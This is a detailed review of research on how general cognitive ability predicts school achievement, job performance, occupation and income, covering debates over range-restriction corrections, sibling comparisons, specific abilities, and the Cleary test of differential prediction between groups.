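Researchers usually test the same children more than once. They check whether reasoning scores on the first test predict later mathematics scores among children whose first mathematics scores were equal. They then check whether first mathematics scores predict later reasoning scores among children whose first reasoning scores were equal.

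Studies differ on whether cognitive ability and school achievement influence each other. Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, found influence in only one direction among primary-school children, although the effect of mathematics on cognitive ability grew slightly over time. Saß, Schütte and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous time models support the reciprocal relations between academic achievement*, found that achievement and fluid intelligence influenced each other among adolescents over a school year. Learning may affect reasoning more as children get older, which would fit both results, but the studies also used different statistical models.

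Measurement error can bias this method, as it can bias studies of schooling that match people on childhood scores. If two children have the same first mathematics score, the one with better reasoning will tend to score higher the next time, even if reasoning has no effect on learning. Ability is also so stable that there are few changes to predict. Experiments would avoid both problems, but while researchers can give some children more teaching and see whether their ability scores rise, they have no reliable way to raise g and see whether children then learn more.

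## How well g predicts job performance

A widely cited estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance is 0.51, and some estimates are higher. That figure comes from American studies of the mid-twentieth century, after two corrections for flaws in the data. In studies from this century, the average uncorrected correlation is 0.16. Most of the gap between the two figures is due to the corrections, although the uncorrected correlations have also fallen.

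Job performance is harder to measure than school achievement. Pupils sit a common examination, but most studies of employees rely only on a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors who know the same employees often rate them quite differently.

### The two corrections

Suppose employees' test scores correlate 0.25 with their supervisors' ratings. An employer wants to predict how well people work, not what one supervisor thinks of them, so researchers correct for the unreliability of the ratings. A common figure for the correlation between two supervisors' ratings is 0.52, from a 1996 meta-analysis. Dividing by its square root gives

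0.25 / √0.52 = 0.35

Hiring researchers do not also correct for error in the test, since employers have to use the test as it is. The result depends on the reliability figure used. It is 0.32 with a reliability of 0.60, another common value, and 0.30 with 0.70.

Range restriction needs a separate correction, because applicants' scores usually vary more than employees' scores. Suppose the standard deviation of applicants' scores is 1.5 times that of employees' scores. Among employees, the test accounts for 0.35² = 0.12 of the variance in performance, and everything else accounts for 0.88. Among applicants, the test's contribution is 1.5² times as large, or 0.27. If everything else still contributes 0.88, the correlation among applicants is

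√(0.27 / (0.27 + 0.88)) = 0.48

In general, if r is the correlation among employees and U is the ratio of the two standard deviations,

correlation among applicants = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Together, the corrections raise the share of variance in job performance that the test explains from 6% to almost 25%. Researchers can check the reliability figure by asking a second supervisor to rate the same employees. U is harder to estimate because few studies record the scores of rejected applicants.

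### Hunter's 0.51

The best-known estimate comes from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of 12 tests that American state employment offices used to match job seekers with jobs. Over several decades the US Employment Service tested workers in hundreds of jobs, and in most of its studies supervisors rated the workers on a standard form. In the early 1980s the psychologist John Hunter analysed 515 of these studies, which covered 38,620 people.

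In jobs of medium complexity, the average raw correlation between ability and ratings was 0.28. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60 for the ratings, which raised this to 0.36. He had no scores for applicants, so he used the spread of scores among workers pooled from all the jobs. The standard deviation within a single job was on average 0.67 of the standard deviation in the pool, which makes U about 1.5. Correcting for this narrower spread raised the correlation to 0.51.

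Hunter and Frank Schmidt repeated the figure in their 1998 summary of 85 years of research on hiring methods. They treated ability as the main predictor and judged other methods by how much they improved predictions based on ability alone.

Hunter's method assumes that the applicants for each job are as varied as the whole workforce. A National Academy of Sciences panel rejected that assumption in 1989 and made no correction for range restriction.

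### Five measures of performance

Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to the Employment Service's technical reports and found 467, which described 630 separate samples. In 39 studies, two or more supervisors had rated the same workers, and their ratings correlated 0.70 on average. That is well above Hunter's 0.60, perhaps because the ratings were collected only for research and the service's analysts helped the supervisors make them.

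Salgado and Moscoso also found slightly less range restriction than Hunter had, with a standard deviation within jobs of 0.73 instead of 0.67. Both changes lower the corrected correlation. The table gives their estimates for jobs of medium complexity, with both corrections. In a work-sample test, a worker does typical tasks from the job, and somebody scores the result.

| Measure of performance | Reliability | Corrected correlation with ability |
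|---|---|---|
| Grades in training | .82 | .64 |
| Work-sample tests | .84 | .55 |
| Instructors' ratings of trainees | .71 | .53 |
| Supervisors' ratings | .70 | .44 |
| Production records | .78 | .37 |

The correlation with g is highest for grades, which most resemble school results, and lowest for production records, which come closest to what an employer pays for. Any single correlation between g and job performance therefore depends partly on how the researchers measured performance.

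### The case against the usual range correction

Salgado and Moscoso still estimated the spread of applicants' scores as Hunter had. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that Hunter's correction and most others like it are much too large. They acknowledged that they had used such corrections and taught them to students.

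Their argument starts from how researchers run these studies. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later compare the scores of those hired with their job performance. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job. About 80% of the GATB studies were concurrent. In the rest, the employment offices tested applicants but did not show employers the scores. So none of these firms had used GATB scores to choose its workers, and the range of scores among workers could shrink only indirectly, through whatever method the firm did use.

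Indirect restriction is usually small. Suppose a firm hires the better half of its applicants after an interview, and interview scores correlate 0.50 with an ability test. Hiring cuts the variance of interview scores to 36% of what it was among applicants. But only 0.50² = 25% of the variance in ability goes with interview scores, and only that part shrinks. The variance in ability falls to

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.84

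of its former size, and the standard deviation to 0.92. To reach Hunter's 0.67, the interview would have to correlate about 0.93 with the ability test. Even if the firm hired only one applicant in twenty, the correlation would have to be 0.80. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between ability tests and the other common hiring methods.

Other meta-analyses took U from the few predictive studies that reported it and applied it to every study. A European meta-analysis led by Salgado in 2003 had estimates of U for only 20 of its 120 studies. It applied their average, 1.61, to all 120, though 78% had tested current employees. Its estimate of the correlation between g and job performance rose from a raw 0.29 to a corrected 0.62.

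The researchers had estimated about half of those 20 values from the share of applicants a firm hired, assuming it chose people by the test alone. Sackett and colleagues show how far off this can be with data from 174 American colleges, which admitted 62% of their applicants on average. If the colleges had gone by SAT scores alone, U would have been 1.54, but it was actually 1.2.

Sackett and colleagues concluded that there was no trustworthy way to correct the ability studies for range restriction, and that leaving it uncorrected would cause less error than applying the usual correction. They corrected only for the unreliability of ratings.

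| Studies | Raw correlation | Reliability of ratings | Corrected for rating error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATB, earlier set | .25 | .60 | .32 |
| GATB, later set | .21 | .60 | .27 |
| Europe | .29 | .52 | .40 |
| United Kingdom | .22 | .60 | .28 |
| Average, weighted by number of people | | | .31 |

Sackett and colleagues calculated a raw correlation of 0.25 for the earlier GATB studies, lower than Hunter's 0.28, because they included jobs of every level of complexity.

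They also recalculated the figures for other hiring methods. According to a summary by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, ranked first at 0.42. Tests of job knowledge followed at 0.40, questionnaires about past experience at 0.38 and work samples at 0.33. Cognitive ability ranked fifth at 0.31.

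### The replies

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out what this meant for employers in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The journal published it with commentaries, several of which defended the larger estimates.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett's group reasoned about how much range restriction there should be instead of looking at how much there was. The GATB manual gives the standard deviation of scores for every sample, and Hunter used those figures. If employees' scores vary less than those of the workforce, the correlation is too low, whatever the cause. Besides selective hiring, firms dismiss weak performers and promote strong ones, and the best applicants may turn the job down. Some firms also check a test they already use for hiring by giving it to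 their current staff.

Ones and Viswesvaran accept that applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce, but a 1994 study that Sackett co-wrote found that applicants' standard deviation was only about 10% smaller on average. They propose reducing Hunter's figure by that amount, which lowers U from about 1.5 to 1.34. Using that value raises the 0.32 for the earlier GATB studies to about 0.42.

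That result still depends on Hunter's figure for the spread within jobs, and other analyses of GATB data give different figures. Salgado and Moscoso cite a 2014 study that put the standard deviation within jobs at 0.88 of the unrestricted value, and suggest that this figure differs from theirs because the researchers calculated it differently. For the later set of 264 studies, Sackett and colleagues give 0.94, at which the correction raises 0.27 only to 0.29.

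Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that range restriction may have occurred even where good information about it is lacking. They prefer using national norms for applicants, adjusted downwards, to assuming there was no restriction. They also cite older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies gave similar raw correlations. In one of them, the correlations were 0.23 for predictive studies and 0.21 for concurrent ones, according to Cucina and Hayes (2023) in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*. If restriction were severe in predictive studies and slight in concurrent ones, the predictive correlations should be clearly lower. The similar correlations therefore show only that restriction was about equal in both. It could have been slight in both, particularly since few predictive studies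 involve hiring on the test score itself.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that firms select on ability even if they never give a test, because the qualifications they ask for and the interviews they hold are both related to g. People also tend to move into jobs that match their ability. Hunter's figure would require a lot of this sorting. If the standard deviation of scores within a job is 0.67 of that in the whole workforce, the variance within jobs is 45% of the total, and the other 55% is between jobs.

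Cucina and Hayes doubt that there was much sorting. They found that most of the GATB jobs were entry-level, that only 4% of the studies involved jobs requiring a degree, and that people judge their own ability too poorly to sort themselves by it. They still defend Hunter's correction, arguing that the whole workforce was the right comparison group because the GATB was a guidance tool for unemployed people, who could have come from anywhere in the workforce.

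This disagreement matters because an employer chooses only among the people who apply, and they may all be fairly able. The larger, fully corrected figure describes a situation no employer faces, in which a random member of the workforce might apply for any job. That figure is more relevant to a careers adviser.

Kulikowski adds that ability tests have been studied in more people than structured interviews (88,894 against 7,864 in the tables of Sackett and colleagues) and are more practical. A firm can buy a ready-made ability test and use it for almost any job, but it has to write a structured interview for each job and train people to conduct it.

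Sackett's group answered the critics in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, noting that most commentaries tried to extend their argument and a smaller number disputed it. Six of the critics then wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), a joint case for using ability tests in hiring and admissions.

In the twentieth-century studies, the true correlation between g and supervisors' ratings probably lies between 0.31 and 0.44. The lower figure assumes no range restriction, which Sackett and colleagues describe as deliberately conservative. The upper figure, from Salgado and Moscoso, still assumes that the workforce can stand in for applicants. Few people who have reanalyzed the GATB data since 1998 have reached 0.51 without using a newer formula for indirect range restriction that makes larger corrections.

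### Studies from this century

Sackett and other colleagues then collected studies done since 2000 for *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023). Across 153 samples with 40,740 people, the average raw correlation between ability and overall job performance was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 after the researchers corrected every study for unreliable performance measures and the predictive studies for range restriction as well.

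Even after allowing for chance and the corrected flaws, the correlation varied between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the true values follow a bell curve, 80% of them lie between about 0.08 and 0.36. Ability is therefore almost always related to performance, but only weakly in some jobs.

The drop from 0.51 to 0.22 overstates the change since Hunter's time because the two figures were corrected differently. The raw correlations, which are a fairer comparison, were 0.25 in the earlier GATB studies and 0.21 in the later ones, and are 0.16 now.

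### Why the correlation might have fallen

One explanation for the fall in the correlation is that work has changed. Ones and Viswesvaran report that Sackett's group pointed to the decline of manufacturing and a greater emphasis on working with people, which depends less on cognitive ability. Critics think changes in work should have raised the correlation, because modern jobs involve more technology and learning, and ability has usually predicted performance better in more complex jobs. Cucina and Hayes call it a paradox that the correlation should fall while jobs become more complex.

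Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, offer an explanation that fits both trends. They examined applicants' scores on the Wonderlic, a short general ability test, over four periods and found that applicants for a given occupation had become more alike. They attribute this to rising education. Many employers now require a degree, which screens for ability before anyone takes a test. Steel and Fariborzi then analysed 649 correlations between job performance and scores on the GATB or the Wonderlic, and found that they had fallen sharply, with or without corrections. At the extreme, ability explained 42.3% of the variance in performance in the older data after correction (a correlation of 0.65) and 2.6% in recent data (a correlation of 0.16). They estimate that range corrections now make little difference in about three-quarters of cases.

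If they are right, ability may matter as much as ever for doing the work, even though a test gives an employer less information than it used to. But a narrower range of scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For that alone to lower the correlation from 0.25 to 0.16, the standard deviation of employees' scores would have had to shrink by more than a third.

A third possibility is that the recent studies are unrepresentative. By 2000 most specialists considered the value of ability tests settled, so Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that later researchers published mainly surprising results, or studies designed to show that a new method improves on the predictions of an ability test alone. Their comment concerned an early version of the meta-analysis, with 114 studies and an estimate of 0.24, and they offered no direct evidence of this bias. The possibility is worth checking, since researchers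 who study a new hiring method have a reason to prefer a low estimate for ability tests.

### Evidence that does not come from supervisors

A supervisor's rating can reflect how helpful or likeable an employee is and how often the supervisor sees them at work, as well as how well they do the job's tasks. Correcting for unreliability removes the effect of random disagreement between supervisors, but not the effect of a bias they share.

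In 1983 Hunter compared how well ability predicts hands-on job tests and supervisors' ratings, using data from outside the GATB. Cucina and Hayes calculated averages from his figures, corrected for the unreliability of the performance measure. Ability correlated 0.49 with the hands-on tests (11 studies, 3,281 people) and 0.27 with the ratings (12 studies, 3,605 people). Neither average is corrected for range restriction, so the dispute over that correction does not affect the comparison.

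Military studies also find that cognitive ability predicts job performance. In Project A, a large US Army study, ability correlated 0.63 with soldiers' technical skill in their own jobs and 0.65 with general soldiering, after correction for range restriction. The raw correlations were 0.43 and 0.47. Ability correlated only 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers. But the two skill measures included written tests of job knowledge, so their correlations with ability are partly correlations between written tests. A meta-analysis of hands-on tests alone, from four branches of the armed forces, found correlations of 0.44 with the general entrance test and 0.55 with combinations of cognitive tests.

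Ability predicts success in training particularly well. Cucina and Hayes cite a correlation of 0.55 across ten US Navy training schools with 26,097 trainees. They also cite a correlation of 0.44, corrected for range restriction, between the entrance test and final school grades for 224,048 people. Training courses usually end in examinations, so this relationship is similar to the one between g and school achievement.

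Sackett's group objects that hands-on tests show how well people work when they try their hardest, not how well they usually work. Cucina and Hayes reply that participants often know the results are only for research, which may make them try less hard. They add that personality predicted technical skill in Project A (0.26) better than it predicted ratings (0.18). If the tests measured only peak performance, personality should have predicted technical skill less well.

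This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because production records measure ordinary output, and in the GATB data they correlated least with ability. An employer who needs people to learn a difficult job and do it correctly has good reason to rely on the hands-on results. For steady output in a job that is quick to learn, the lower figures are probably a better guide.

Cucina and Hayes also cite a study of 14,892 people in which reasoning scores correlated 0.27 with accuracy in shooting a handgun at a stationary target. They argue that it would be odd for reasoning to predict marksmanship better than it predicts performance in a whole job. This would be less surprising if shooting scores measure marksmanship more accurately than ratings measure job performance.

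### Job complexity

Hunter sorted jobs by complexity, based on how much they require people to work with information, such as by coordinating or designing, or to set up complicated equipment. In 1984 he and Ronda Hunter reported that ability predicted performance best in the most complex jobs. Schmidt and colleagues reanalysed the same results in 2008 with the newer formula for indirect range restriction, which gives a larger correction. Ones and Viswesvaran recommend that employers use figures calculated this way. The table gives these estimates as Salgado and Moscoso report them, followed by Salgado and Moscoso's own estimates.

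| Analysis | Low complexity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Hunter, 1984 | .39 | .50 | .56 |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2008 | .50 | .62 | .68 |
| Salgado and Moscoso | .32 | .44 | .50 |

The level of validity depends on the corrections, but the gap between the simplest and the most complex jobs is 0.17 or 0.18 in every row. The three analyses use largely the same GATB data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

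Supervisors also agree less about people in complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of 0.48 for ratings in high-complexity jobs and 0.60 in low-complexity ones. Correcting for this would raise a raw correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 in a complex job and 0.32 in a simple one. Using one reliability for all jobs therefore makes the effect of complexity look a little smaller than it is.

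The correlation between g and success in training varies less with job complexity than the correlation between g and job performance does. Salgado and Moscoso estimate the training correlations at 0.55, 0.58 and 0.62 for jobs of low, medium and high complexity. People have to learn even simple jobs.

### Narrow abilities

For many years, most researchers on hiring believed that specific abilities, such as spatial or clerical ability, add almost nothing to predictions of job performance once an employer knows an applicant's general ability. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, suspected that this was because earlier studies had mostly tested the narrow abilities most closely related to g.

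An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose general ability correlates 0.31 with performance and a narrow ability correlates 0.25 with it. If the two abilities correlate 0.80 with each other, using both tests gives

√((0.31² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.31 × 0.25 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.31

so the narrow test adds nothing. If they correlate only 0.30, the same calculation gives 0.35. The narrow test is no better than before at predicting performance, but now it measures something the general test has missed.

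In their meta-analysis, Nye and colleagues found that the narrow abilities least related to g substantially improved predictions of task performance, training performance, and how much people helped their colleagues and organisation beyond their formal duties. Narrow abilities closely related to g add little, which explains the earlier results.

Adding tests does not always improve prediction. Hunter's measure of ability added a computation test to the GATB's general score and counted vocabulary and arithmetic reasoning twice. Salgado and Moscoso found that the general score alone predicted job performance slightly better overall.

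### What the correlations mean for hiring

If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation translates into the chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job. The chance is

50% + arcsin(r) / 180°

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in degrees, whose sine is r. With no correlation the chance is 50%. The same formula gives the chance that, of two randomly chosen applicants, the one with the higher score will do the job better.

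The table applies this to three of the estimates. The last column shows the average recruit's expected performance, as a percentile among all applicants, if a firm hires the top fifth on the test. Hiring at random would give the 50th percentile.

| Correlation | Variance explained | In the top half on the job, if in the top half on the test | Average recruit, if the firm hires the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
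| .22 | 5% | 57% | 62nd percentile |
| .31 | 10% | 60% | 67th percentile |
| .51 | 26% | 67% | 76th percentile |

At any of these correlations, test scores predict one person's performance poorly. Even at 0.51, a third of the people who score in the top half on the test perform in the bottom half on the job. A firm that hires hundreds of people can still gain a good deal, because the individual errors largely average out. Hiring the top fifth of scorers raises average performance by 0.31 of a standard deviation at a correlation of 0.22, and by 0.71 at 0.51.

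The gain also depends on how selective the firm can be. If it has to hire four out of every five applicants, a correlation of 0.22 raises average performance by only 0.08 of a standard deviation. If it has to hire everyone who applies, the test gives no gain.

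## How well g predicts occupation and income

Studies of job performance cover only people who already have the job, so they miss any influence of g on which occupations people enter. To measure that influence, researchers test people when they are young and record their education, occupation and income years later.

The Estonian sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined such studies in a 2007 meta-analysis, which he reprinted in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015). He left out studies that measured intelligence and success at the same time, because a good education or job might raise a test score. To limit range restriction, he also left out samples drawn from a single occupation or only from college graduates. He had intelligence scores for 65 samples, most of them American.

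The table gives his average correlations, corrected for measurement error but not for range restriction. Occupation here means job status, usually measured on a scale that reflects the typical pay and education of people in that job.

| Measured in youth | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, all studies | .56 | .43 | .20 |
| Intelligence, best studies | .56 | .45 | .23 |
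| Index of parents' status | .55 | .38 | .18 |
| Father's education | .50 | .31 | .17 |
| Parents' income | .39 | .27 | .20 |
| School grades | .53 | .37 | .09 |

In the best studies, people took an intelligence test before age 19, and researchers recorded their occupation or income after age 29. Intelligence correlated 0.45 with occupation. By the formula used for hiring, that means 65% of people in the top half on intelligence reach the top half of occupations. For income, the figure is 57%.

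Parents' status predicts education about as well as intelligence does, but intelligence has a clearer advantage in predicting occupation. Strenze found 14 samples with both measures. Intelligence predicted occupation significantly better in seven of them, and parents' status did so in none. For income, parents' status was the significantly better predictor in three of 12 samples and intelligence in two.

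### Why income is hardest to predict

Nothing in the table predicts income well. Even people's own level of education correlated only 0.29 with their income in another meta-analysis that Strenze cites.

One reason is that able people do not all want the best-paid jobs. Lang and Kell point out in *General Mental Ability and Specific Abilities* that someone may choose to be a judge for the prestige and security, although the state pays a fixed salary. Other jobs, such as diving for the oil and gas industry, pay well but have little prestige because few people know they exist.

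Pay also depends on the industry. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must…*, Böhm used Swedish and American data to study finance, where wages have risen very sharply in recent decades, and found no sign that finance workers had become more able, either on average or at the top.

In Strenze's data, the correlation between intelligence and income rises with age until 40, from 0.01 at ages 20 to 24 to 0.20 at 25 to 29, 0.27 at 30 to 34 and 0.31 at 35 to 39. After 40 it is about 0.24, but that drop is based on few samples. At 22, many of the most able people are still studying or have just started work, while others have been earning for years.

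A second explanation, the gravitational hypothesis, is that people gradually move into jobs that match their ability. The correlation between g and occupation fits this only early on, rising from 0.35 in the early twenties to 0.44 in the late twenties. It hardly changes after that, so most of the sorting seems to happen before 30.

Falch and Sandgren (2008), in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, found that the effect of ability at age ten on earnings from age 20 to 65 similarly grew early in people's careers and then levelled off. According to a later article by Falch and Sandgren Massih, the data cover every third-grader in the Swedish city of Malmö in 1938.

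### Top earners

An overall correlation between g and income does not show whether the link holds at the very top. The Nordic countries have suitable data for checking this, because conscripts there took cognitive tests and government registers record their later earnings.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men. Better-paid men had higher cognitive ability scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Yet the top 1% earned twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023).

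Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found the opposite in Finland and Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), average ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Almost none of the men with the lowest scores were top earners, though some high scorers earned very little. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to the Swedish study, adds that this shape does not depend on how researchers scale ability and earnings.

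The Swedish level of one standard deviation is less surprising than it looks. Suppose ability and earnings correlate 0.4 and both follow a bell curve. The top 1% of earners are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in earnings, so their average ability would be

0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07

standard deviations above the mean. At the 90th percentile of earnings it would be 0.5. The unusual part of the Swedish result is therefore the flat line between these two points. With larger samples from two neighbouring countries pointing the other way, it is a poor basis for general claims that top pay has nothing to do with ability. All three countries' data cover only men, a limit that the University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledges for the Swedish study.

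### Family background

Children of educated, well-off parents tend to score higher on tests and get better jobs. Perhaps the parents' advantages produce both, and the score itself has no influence. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that intelligence matters more than parents' status, and critics replied that the book's measure of parents' status was poor.

Strenze's figures allow a rough check. If parents' status produced the whole link between intelligence and occupation, the correlation between the two would equal the product of their correlations with parents' status. Intelligence typically correlates about 0.3 with parents' status, and occupation correlates 0.38 with it, so the result would be

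0.3 × 0.38 = 0.11

The actual correlation is 0.43. Even if intelligence correlated 0.5 with parents' status, the product would be only 0.19.

But an index of parents' education, jobs and possessions leaves out much of what a family gives a child. Comparing siblings controls for everything they share, including their home, neighbourhood and usually their school.

Edwards and DeYoung (2026), in *More than General Intelligence*, made this comparison with the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, two US government surveys that have followed people for decades. The first began in 1979 with people aged 14 to 22, and the second in 1997 with people aged 12 to 16. Nearly all the first group and most of the second took the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the test the US military uses to select recruits, which gave samples of 11,914 and 7,008. The 1979 cohort included more than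 2,000 sets of full siblings.

The researchers split each score into a family average and the person's distance from it. If two sisters score 110 and 100, their family average is 105 and their distances are +5 and −5. If family background fully explained the link between scores and later success, the higher-scoring sister would do no better than the other.

A difference of one standard deviation in g between siblings went with a difference of 0.40 standard deviations in occupational status, compared with 0.53 for the same difference between families. About three-quarters of the link therefore remains when people share a home. Edwards and DeYoung calculate that measurement error cannot explain the whole gap, so something that families share probably strengthens the link.

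The sibling comparison makes it more likely that g influences careers but doesn't prove it, because siblings still differ in their genes, health, personality and friends, any of which could affect both scores and careers. The result also comes from only one cohort, since the model for the 1997 siblings did not reach a solution.

### What specific abilities add

Edwards and DeYoung mainly wanted to know how much specific abilities matter once g is taken into account. They used ten ASVAB subtests, adjusted for sex, ethnicity and age, and fitted a bifactor model with g and three specific abilities:

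- "Tech" is knowledge of cars, tools, machines and electronics.
- Speed is quick performance on simple tasks, such as easy sums or translating numbers into letters.
- "Math-verbal" is the difference between mathematical and verbal skill. A high score means that someone is better with numbers than with words, compared with other people at the same level of g.

They then used these abilities to predict the highest year of schooling people completed, and their average income and occupational status over many years. The factors are uncorrelated, so the figures can be read as correlations.

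| Outcome | Cohort | g | Speed | Math-verbal | Tech | Specific abilities, relative to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1979 | .63 | .08 | .08 | −.17 | 32% |
| Education | 1997 | .55 | .01 | .00 | −.18 | 33% |
| Income | 1979 | .34 | .20 | .00 | .00 | 57% |
| Income | 1997 | .28 | .01 | .09 | .02 | 35% |
| Occupation | 1979 | .53 | .12 | .06 | −.16 | 40% |
| Occupation | 1997 | .47 | .02 | .00 | −.14 | 30% |

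The last column gives the combined correlation of the three specific abilities as a percentage of the correlation of g. For occupation in the 1979 cohort, the combined correlation is √(0.12² + 0.06² + 0.16²) = 0.21, which is 40% of the 0.53 correlation of g.

At the same level of g, people who knew more about cars and electronics left school earlier and had lower-status jobs. Technical knowledge was the only specific ability with consistent results in both cohorts. It had zero correlation with income overall, but men with more of it earned slightly more and women with more of it earned slightly less. All these links also appeared between siblings in the 1979 cohort.

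Adding the three specific abilities to g raises the correlation with occupation from 0.53 to √(0.53² + 0.21²) = 0.57. Alone, g explains 28% of the variance, and the specific abilities add about 4 percentage points, so "40% as important" makes their contribution sound larger than it is. The PsyPost headline for Dolan (2026), *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success*, therefore overstates it.

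The choice of scale also explains much of the apparent conflict with earlier research. In 1991, Ree and Earles found that adding the specific abilities in the ASVAB raised the explained variance in performance from 17% to 18%, and they described those abilities as "not much more than g". On the scale that Edwards and DeYoung use, the same result makes the specific abilities about 24% as important as g (√0.01 / √0.17), a little below Edwards and DeYoung's own range of 30% to 57%.

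Researchers also disagree about how to divide the explained variance between g and specific abilities. Suppose a general test and a verbal test each correlate 0.4 with job prestige and 0.7 with each other. Together they explain 18.8% of the variance in prestige. If the general test gets all the shared credit, it explains 16% and the verbal test adds 2.8%. If they split the credit equally, each explains 9.4%. Kell and Lang (2018) point out in *The Great Debate* that the first method makes sense if g causes the specific abilities, as in a higher-order model. Otherwise, nothing justifies giving g all the shared credit.

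Lang and Kell applied both methods to a large American sample tested at school, predicting pay and job prestige 11 years later and income 51 years later. When the explained variance that g shares with specific abilities was credited to g, g was the dominant predictor, with one exception. When the shared variance was divided between them, specific abilities accounted for most of the explained variance. Mutualism and Thomson's sampling model would support dividing it, so researchers cannot settle this dispute until they settle what produces g.

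Specific abilities are more useful for predicting the kind of work people do. Coyle (2018), in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, reports that people who are better at mathematics than at verbal tasks tend to go into science and engineering, while people with the opposite profile tend to go into the humanities. In the 1979 cohort, technical ability was high among mechanics and metal workers and low among lawyers and teachers.

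In the same data, differences between 66 occupational groups accounted for 24% of the variance in g. The other 76% was within groups, so the standard deviation within an occupation was about √0.76 = 0.87 of the overall standard deviation. Hunter used a much lower ratio, 0.67, to correct his job-performance correlations for range restriction. Narrower occupational groups would probably give a ratio somewhat below 0.87.

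Edwards and DeYoung are cautious about causes. A teenager who loves cars will learn about them, and that interest could explain both a high score on the car questions and a job as a mechanic. Specific abilities might also matter less, or differently, with ordinary intelligence tests, which have no questions about car repair or electronics. The speed and math-verbal scores did not measure quite the same thing in the two cohorts, which may be why their effects changed.

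### The role of credentials

Many universities and some employers select people by test scores, which might be the main reason intelligence leads to good jobs. In that case, a high score would help even if the ability behind it were useless at work.

Testing by employers is probably not the main reason intelligence correlates with occupation. Employers in the United States cut back on intelligence tests after heavy criticism from the 1960s on, but Strenze found no fall in the correlation in his mostly American data. The corrected correlation was 0.43 for outcomes measured in the 1960s and 0.41 for those measured between 1990 and 2003. The correlations also did not differ significantly between the United States and other Western countries.

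Education is a more important gate. In the 1979 cohort, education correlated 0.60 with occupational status, and g correlated 0.63 with education and 0.53 with occupational status. Among people with the same g, the remaining effect of education on status is

(0.60 − 0.63 × 0.53) / (1 − 0.63²) = 0.44

About half of g's link with occupation therefore goes through education (0.63 × 0.44 = 0.28, out of 0.53). The same calculation for income gives about a third. These estimates are rough because years of schooling does not measure what people studied or where.

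Falch and Sandgren found that ability affected earnings mostly through education. Age at testing could explain why their result differs from the American ones. The Malmö children took their tests at ten, before they or their parents had made most of the choices about schooling. Many of the Americans were 18 or older, so their scores already included some of what they had learned in school, which is counted as part of g in the calculation.

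Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024) found in *Evolving Returns to Personality* that cognitive ability and conscientiousness lead to more education and high-paying jobs, while extraversion predicts less education and more work experience.

Where intelligence raises income through education, the reason may be that courses teach skills employers need, or that a degree gets an applicant past the first round of selection. School grades seem to fit the second explanation, since they predict education nearly as well as intelligence does but hardly predict income. But grades probably predict income poorly partly because girls get better grades and women earn less on average. College grades also correlated 0.28 with income in a meta-analysis that Strenze cites, which would be odd if employers cared only whether someone had a degree.

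## Whether test scores predict equally well for different groups

Universities and employers that select by test score usually apply one rule to everybody, and a rule that works well on average can still misjudge members of some groups. Differential validity means that the correlation between test scores and later performance differs between groups. Differential prediction means that people with the same score later perform differently, on average, depending on their group.

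### The Cleary test

The usual check for differential prediction comes from Anne Cleary, who applied it to data from three colleges in the 1960s. Suppose a firm employs 800 people from group A, who average 60 on a test, and 200 from group B, who average 50. The standard deviation is 10 in both groups. Supervisors' ratings are related to scores as follows:

group A: average rating = 31 + 0.4 × score

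group B: average rating = 27 + 0.4 × score

A single line fitted to all 1,000 employees predicts a rating of 27 + 0.455 × score, or 49.8 for anyone who scores 50. Members of B with that score average 47, so the line overpredicts their performance by 2.8 points. Members of A with that score average 51, so it underpredicts theirs by 1.2 points. Using this line to select applicants would therefore favour those from B over those from A.

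Cleary's method puts both groups into one equation:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × G + b₃ × G × score

where G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Here b₂ is −4 and b₃ is 0. Researchers check whether the terms with G improve the prediction by more than chance would. If only b₂ differs from zero, the gap between the groups is the same at every score (an intercept difference). If b₃ differs from zero, the gap changes with the score (a slope difference).

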